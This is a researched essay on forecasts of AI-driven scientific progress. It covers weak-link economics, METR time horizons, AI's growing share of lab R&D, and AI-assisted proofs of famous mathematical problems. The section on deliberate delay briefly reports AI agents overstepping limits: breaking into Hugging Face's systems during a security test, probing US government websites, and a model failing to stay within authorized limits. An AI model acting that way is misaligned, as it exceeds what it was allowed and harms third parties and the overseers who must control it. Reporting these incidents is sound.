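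Jones calls AI "likely" the most transformative technology of the modern era, and he argues that its effects on health may matter more than its effects on growth. This is an important concession to Amodei, because a cure for Alzheimer's could transform millions of lives and barely appear in economic statistics. Slow growth would therefore be much stronger evidence against forecasts of abundance than against forecasts of cures. Weak links still limit progress within medicine, however, because even a drug designed instantly has to go through trials.

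Jones's theory also suggests that harm could come sooner than benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that growth speeds up only after machines have replaced the vast majority of weak links, but that breaking a single link can do great damage, as in attacks on the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model leaves out what is new about AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks, but companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because removing those would be most profitable. The model also has no digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies invested in them, and it doesn't distinguish AI's work on improving AI from any other research. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model with them.

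A bolder reply, the Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because the blogger expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy rather than people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. The blogger expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. If companies can hire robot electricians by then, the slow version of the model will look badly wrong. If they can't, 30% growth by 2040 will look much less likely.

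### More research can mean fewer new ideas

The roadmaps also assume that more research leads to more understanding. Johan Chu and James Evans tested something close to this by analysing over a billion citations in 241 subjects. As Narayanan and Kapoor report in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in subjects that produce more papers, which they call an "ossification of canon". A likely reason is that researchers can't read thousands of new papers a year, so they keep citing well-known ones.

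Narayanan and Kapoor think this may describe AI research itself. The number of machine learning papers has been doubling in less than two years, but one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade despite its well-known limitations. Before that, the field neglected neural networks for decades, which in hindsight was a serious mistake.

AI could make the problem worse because it makes papers easier to write and works best on questions that already have plenty of data. Gil's preference for such questions in the Genesis Mission is sensible for one programme, but if most laboratories did the same, researchers would crowd into well-measured problems like protein structure and neglect poorly measured ones, possibly including the cause of Alzheimer's.

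Competition can waste the extra effort too. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that productivity gains in science often feed an arms race between researchers without benefiting society. If AI let every laboratory submit twice as many grant applications but the budget stayed the same, reviewers would have twice the work and no more research would get done.

Chu and Evans studied crowded subjects, though, not the effects of AI tools, so their result supports the worry about AI only by analogy. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a subject may attract many researchers after its best ideas have been found. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest measuring how often new central ideas replace old ones, which could help settle the question. If that rate rose in the fields that used AI most, it would be evidence against the pessimists. Narayanan and Kapoor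 leave open whether research done by AI could help.

Optimists can answer with Amodei's point about unpromising side projects, which fits Chu and Evans's finding that new ideas struggle for attention. A young biologist who spends five years on an unfashionable idea takes a career risk. A laboratory with a million AIs doing research could assign a few thousand of them to such ideas without that risk.

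The benefit of running many copies of an AI model depends on how differently they think. A million copies of one model have the same training and may find the same ideas promising, so their ideas could be less varied than those of a much smaller group of people. If the copies think more alike than human scientists do, the allowance for duplicated work in MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model is too small.

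## When AI systems will be able to run research

A million copies of an AI model can speed up science only if a single copy can carry out a research project from start to finish. The roadmaps assume that a single copy will soon be able to do this, which takes more than answering hard questions. Epoch AI, a research group, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to study, designing the study, building the code and data, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI uses these phases to classify its own staff's work. AI systems now do much of the building and running, while people still make most of the decisions about what to study. Forecasters disagree mainly about how long this division of work will last.

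### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then give the tasks to AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might spend only minutes on a task that takes a person two hours, whether it succeeds or fails.

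A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The shorter horizon matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

Time horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the change, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers can't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, once it takes up a large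 share of their computing budget.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. Testers need plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR has few tasks that long, so one or two lucky results could shift the estimate by hours. The measure is therefore of little use for judging how far the stronger models released since then have come.

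A sixteen-hour task takes a person two working days, while powerful AI as Amodei describes it must handle tasks that take weeks. A month of work is about 170 hours, roughly ten times as long. If the length of task that models can handle grows tenfold a year from spring 2026, it would reach a month in spring 2027. At threefold a year, it would take until about spring 2028. Even then, models would fail half the time at tasks of that length, and this estimate is for software tasks with answers that testers can check.

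### What the companies measure

The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the company's targets in autumn 2025 for a research intern and an automated researcher. OpenAI says it now has the intern, and its evidence shows very heavy use of AI. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

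Those figures measure effort, though, and an agent can work hard without making progress. Success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, are more informative. They generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents produced. "Intern" seems a fair word for agents at this level, since interns do useful work and need supervision.

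Anthropic uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work reached AL5.

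Anthropic's own models made these ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The models could overestimate Claude's share, but they would have done so in February too, so the rise is more believable than the 26% figure itself. The rise could still mislead, because if Claude took on thousands of small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, its share might grow without people handing over any of their own work.

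### An outside look at the pace

Neither company's figures measure how much faster AI is improving as a result. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration. In November 2026, METR found something close to that after spending about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimates that the overall acceleration is about twofold but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty,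 and says that AI helps mainly as an assistant.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

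This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals by saying the details could help other companies go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much" (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR warns that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which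 would make any later period look fast.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats that as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Staff had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times.

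Weak links would explain some of the gap between 12 and 2 even if the staff had judged themselves accurately. If AI made half of a company's research work instantaneous but didn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments, the company would move only twice as fast.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

An AI assistant that doubles a laboratory's pace is still some way from being able to run it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could run research themselves by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for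 each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful chips. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

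Poor judgment caused the failures. Both agents began with hypotheses similar to the human researchers', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the humans later raised, but the agents added caveats to their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

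Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", are on the team, so the result suits a view they already held. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, and Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews for others to judge. A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

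Other evidence on judgment is more favourable to AI. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. However, choosing a good next step in a project that somebody else designed is easier than designing one, and Anthropic was evaluating its own models.

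Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development needs open-ended research. Much of it may consist of raising a known score, which agents do well. If so, AI could speed up its own development for years without learning to recognize a dead end. That weakness would matter less for OpenAI's 2028 target than for Amodei's forecast, because researchers looking for the cause of Alzheimer's disease have no score to raise.

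### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

The boldest forecasts depend on AI improving AI so effectively that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding chips and staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would begin.

They multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort going into them have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. The second, $\varepsilon$, is the proportional gain in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The third is how far AI improves when algorithms do, which they put at about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

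$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon > 0.15$$

So each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ properly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. This gives 9% a point, since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, but they consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold gain would give less than 3% a point.

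October's twelvefold figure would give a gain of 17% per point over the same 16 points, just above the threshold. That overstates the gain per point, because the October model is presumably well ahead of Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more points. The figure also relies on the polls that METR distrusts. Still, all of these estimates are averages since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so the latest point may be worth more than the average. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

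METR's twofold figure is compatible with theirs, because progress can run at double its old speed while still relying on a growing supply of chips and researchers. It is unclear what happens if that supply tightens. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power and data among the inputs that could run short. METR, by contrast, saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said that it wasn't confident and that its view had changed several times.

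A self-sustaining acceleration could also be limited to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than in messier ones. Such a limited acceleration would fit the first phase of Wissner-Gross and Diamandis's schedule but help biology much less.

### The spread of forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will reach this level differ by more than 20 years, partly because they predict different events. The table adds Amodei's 5 to 10 years to each forecast date, as if each event were the arrival of powerful AI.

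| Forecaster | Event | Date | Plus 5 to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers (scenario) | 2027 | 2032 to 2037 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision (target) | March 2028 | 2033 to 2038 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | AI that could build its own successor (60% chance) | End of 2028 | 2033 to 2038 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Artificial general intelligence (median) | About 2029 | 2034 to 2039 |
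| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 (median) | 2047 | 2052 to 2057 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | 2055 to 2060 |

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published *AI 2027* as a plausible path, though its members' median dates were somewhat later than the scenario's. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. He says a naive extrapolation suggests AI could fully automate its own improvement in less than a year, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

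The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, defining AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition is broader than those in the forecasts about AI research, since it also covers lawyers and accountants, but it sets a lower bar in any one field than Amodei's Nobel laureate. The 2050 median is conditional on AGI existing before 2100. The typical expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% (half of 80%), and an unconditional median would be later than 2050.

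Recent surprises have mostly supported the earlier dates. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Fourteen months later, METR used a different measure and estimated Anthropic's acceleration at around twofold. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. This is a good reason to move forecasts of automated AI research earlier, but a weaker reason to move a forecast about every office profession, because the acceleration METR measured was in well-specified tasks.

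### The same roadmap with three start dates

Suppose that Amodei is entirely right about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and only its arrival date is uncertain.

| Powerful AI arrives | A century of progress is complete | In time for 2035? |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2033 to 2038 | Only if it takes seven years or less |
| 2035 | 2040 to 2045 | No |
| 2050 | 2055 to 2060 | No |

For Amodei's forecast to come true in full by 2035, powerful AI has to arrive by 2030 if the century of progress takes five years, and had to arrive by 2025 if it takes ten. For the forecast to come true by 2030, powerful AI had to arrive by 2025 even if the progress takes only five years. It did not, so the forecast can no longer come true in full by 2030.

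His earliest start date, 2026, also looks too soon. The year is nearly over, and agents still need human help with many half-day tasks. No publicly known system fits his description of powerful AI.

Roadmaps with calendar dates leave less time for the work if capable AI comes late. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis's deadline is 2035 regardless of when AI arrives, so powerful AI in 2030 would leave five years for everything that depends on it.

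### Deliberate delay

All of these dates assume that companies build each new model as soon as they can, but in 2026 companies sometimes delayed training or releases. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

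A pause of a few weeks hardly affects a ten-year forecast, especially if the chips stay in use. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model. In the training work it analysed, the number of chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI says other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so total use hardly changed. Some of that work presumably still advances AI, so pausing one model slows progress much less than pausing research would.

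In his September essay, Amodei called for a larger slowdown across the industry so that safety work could catch up, and spoke of gaining "an extra year or two". If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, this would delay it to 2029 or 2030, and the century of medical progress he forecasts would be complete between 2034 and 2040. With a two-year delay, only the fastest version of that forecast would meet a 2035 deadline.

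It is doubtful that anyone will slow down that much. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. METR's account shows that Anthropic finished training another internal model in September or October. This suggests that Amodei's own company had not slowed much by then, which is consistent with his call for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if such coordination happened.

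Local opposition can also cause delays. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Wissner-Gross and Diamandis imagine a safety disaster that freezes progress, but their schedule doesn't allow for a shorter, planned slowdown. A year or two of caution might bring the cures sooner if it prevented such a freeze.

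## Mathematics and software: the first fields due to be solved

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis date the first phase of their Solution Wavefront to 2026 and 2027, so people can already test its predictions. They expect computer checking of proofs and programs to be cheap and routine by the end of 2027. In early December 2026, mathematics was much closer to this goal than software was.

### From exam questions to open problems

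AI models first mastered problems with known answers. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Epoch had fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections explain little of the jump. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%.

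Open problems are much harder. Epoch also tested Astra on 68 unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Astra solved 2 (3%) within a fixed budget. This is arguably the more impressive score, because nobody had solved those two problems before.

AI also settled, or claimed to settle, much more famous questions during 2026.

| Problem | Announced | Claim | Outside checks by early December |
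|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | July, Anthropic mathematician | False | Confirmed in Lean by the next morning |
| Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | September, OpenAI | Smooth flow can break down | Lean code probably right, but doesn't match the paper |
| 372 groups of problems (722 manuscripts) | October, OpenAI | Full or partial answers | About half lacked full verification at release |
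| Yang–Mills theory, first half of the problem | October, OpenAI | The theory is mathematically sound | Five physicists satisfied; written proof unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | November, Anthropic mathematician | True | Lean specialists certified statement and proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations, without a force | November, same mathematician and a colleague | Smooth flow can break down | None reported |

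The Jacobian conjecture was the easiest to check. It concerns polynomial maps, which send each point in space to another point using only sums and products of its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near a point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the map never sends two points to the same place. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that an AI model had found a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result. Anyone with standard algebra software can calculate the determinant and try the three points.

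### How a computer checks a proof

Most proofs are too long to check like that, so mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing out a statement and every step of its proof. One large part of Lean translates shorthand into a bare logical form, and a small part, the kernel, checks the result one step at a time. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without understanding its business.

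Until recently, translating proofs into a form a computer can check took people too long to be routine. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and ended up 99% sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, and finished in 2014, 11 years after announcing the project. Anthropic's Claude needed only 11 days to write a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learned nothing about mathematics from the result. He has a point, since mathematicians have had a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, but the result did show that AI could do the translation.

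Lean is especially useful for AI because language models produce so many wrong answers that look right. Buzzard told Fortune that they fill gaps with plausible-sounding steps and, unlike a human colleague, have no reputation to lose. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that in the first round of First Proof, a test built from mathematicians' own research questions, the models together solved perhaps eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" (Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

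An automatic checker makes even a very unreliable model useful. Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly once in every thousand attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one correct proof in 5,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

A checker lets the computer throw out the failed proofs, and developers can use the correct ones to train the next model. Otherwise, somebody would have to find about five correct proofs among 4,995 wrong ones. Attempts by the same model aren't independent, so the true chance of success is lower, but people working by hand couldn't use this method.

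Lean can still mislead people. On 12 November, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims Lean has checked. Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

In September a security company showed that a bug in Lean let a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass its checks (Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)). Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Mathematicians also guard against such bugs by running a proof through several versions of the kernel written in different programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them (Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

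A person has to answer Buzzard's first question. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote a faulty definition of "prime" that included every odd number, the formal statement would be trivial to prove, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved.

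### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. The institute poses the question in four versions, and OpenAI claimed to have proved the two in which a flow breaks down (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)). In its proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force pushes it, and at some point the flow breaks down although its total energy stays finite. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and the Lean verification took another 17 hours.

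OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and Lean code, but the two don't match. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found the mismatch, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, the Lean check didn't cover the argument in the paper.

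There is also a dispute about how much of the work was the AI's own. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their Codex sessions helped improve its models. If the data helped, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can find such ideas alone.

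Alpöge and Buckmaster later claimed a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. By late November they hadn't released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*).

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in a single day. An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Less than 24 hours later, the company withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that one (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also corrected 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, a low error rate for unreviewed work, but readers may find more errors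 in the rest.

Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, and only one had passed a Lean check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model had tried thousands of questions. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, it answered, even partially, fewer than one in five. That would still be a remarkable rate for open problems, especially since the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

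### Yang–Mills and Riemann

Yang–Mills theory underlies the standard account of three of the four fundamental forces in physics, a field that the announcement of *Solve Everything* also put in phase one. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is the first half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right question. They added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

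The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof an important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work, because experiments already support the theory. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished it by the 1990s. That supports Amodei's view that a shortage of talent holds discoveries back, at least where the work is pure thought. But Witten sees no comparable head start on the second half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

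The result on the Riemann hypothesis is both the best verified and the most famous of the big results. Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at certain trivial points and on one vertical line in the complex plane. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given value differs as little as possible from the standard estimate (Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*). On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code that he had written with Claude.

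Lean specialists answered all four of Buzzard's questions within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks at MIT, put the chance of an error at approximately zero.

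The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that its rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). A proof that first appeared in November 2026 can't meet them before late 2028, after phase one has ended.

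The proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. In September, OpenAI had assigned its agents all six remaining Millennium problems, including Riemann, but announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler problem he already understood, then Claude supplied key steps. A different model with a different budget might have managed without him, but nobody has shown that.

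Mathematicians working without AI may also have been close to an answer. On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the hypothesis after almost 12 years of work without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former adviser, called it credible and without major gaps, according to the New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If Masullo's proof holds up, AI may have produced the answer only a year or two sooner than people would have without it.

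Still, mathematicians' estimates of AI have quickly gone out of date. In July, Buzzard thought models couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. He was right about the weaknesses he described, but four months later a model working with one expert produced something far longer.

### A correct proof that nobody understands

For most of history, the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning, so a person who knew that a theorem was true usually had some idea why. Lean checks proofs by computer, so a person can now know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

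Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof on those terms. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, who had never claimed to have written the proof in the traditional sense, and said that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and James Maynard of Oxford said that mathematicians wanted to know why it was true.

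Some go further and deny that the problem is solved. Valery Kozlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences says that solving a problem means publishing an article that sets out the main ideas and what is new about them (Vesti.ru's *Математик Козлов назвал сложности с использованием ИИ в математике*). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that gives people insight. The dispute is partly about definitions, since the hypothesis is true whether or not the code counts as a proof.

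But the lack of understanding also causes practical problems. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, discovered in October that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his research, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof (Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report). Researchers can cite a theorem whose proof they don't understand, but they can't easily adapt its method to another problem.

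The same applies to uses outside mathematics. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to combine ideas from several fields and ask the right question first. The mathematician Terence Tao, who helped develop it, now wants his colleagues to give more credit for "digesting" proofs, meaning simplifying them and connecting them to what people already know.

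Other mathematicians are happier. Marcus du Sautoy said AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that otherwise he would probably have died without knowing the answer. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College regards the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it uses structures that people built, though she worries about AI companies capturing the field. Litt says his job wouldn't change even if AI could prove everything, because the job is to understand things.

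People also still choose the questions. Buzzard said in July that machines were "abysmal" at this, and that the questions they generate are either boring or obviously true or false. The famous results of 2026 aren't evidence against him, because people had posed all of those problems decades earlier. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had also suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge.

### More code, but not more downloads

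Software should suit the same methods, because a computer can immediately run a program and check whether it passes its tests. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify software with formal proofs, which can cover all inputs but require an exact statement of what the program should do.

That statement is easy to get wrong even for a simple task. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of names, with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would pass, since an empty list is in order. The developer must also require the output to contain the same names as the input. A full specification is practical for a sorting program or an encryption routine, but nobody can write one for a good video game. The spacecraft guidance program in the prologue of *Solve Everything* is a favourable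 case, because engineers can state much of what it has to do in equations.

For most software, the best evidence comes from what developers release and what people use. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Lynn Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). At 180%, developers would be doing more than twice as much coding per release.

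Some of the extra code may improve quality, which a count of releases doesn't measure. But the weak-link theory predicts this pattern. AI speeds up writing code, while people still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade others to use the software. Doubling the number of apps won't double their use, because users have limited time.

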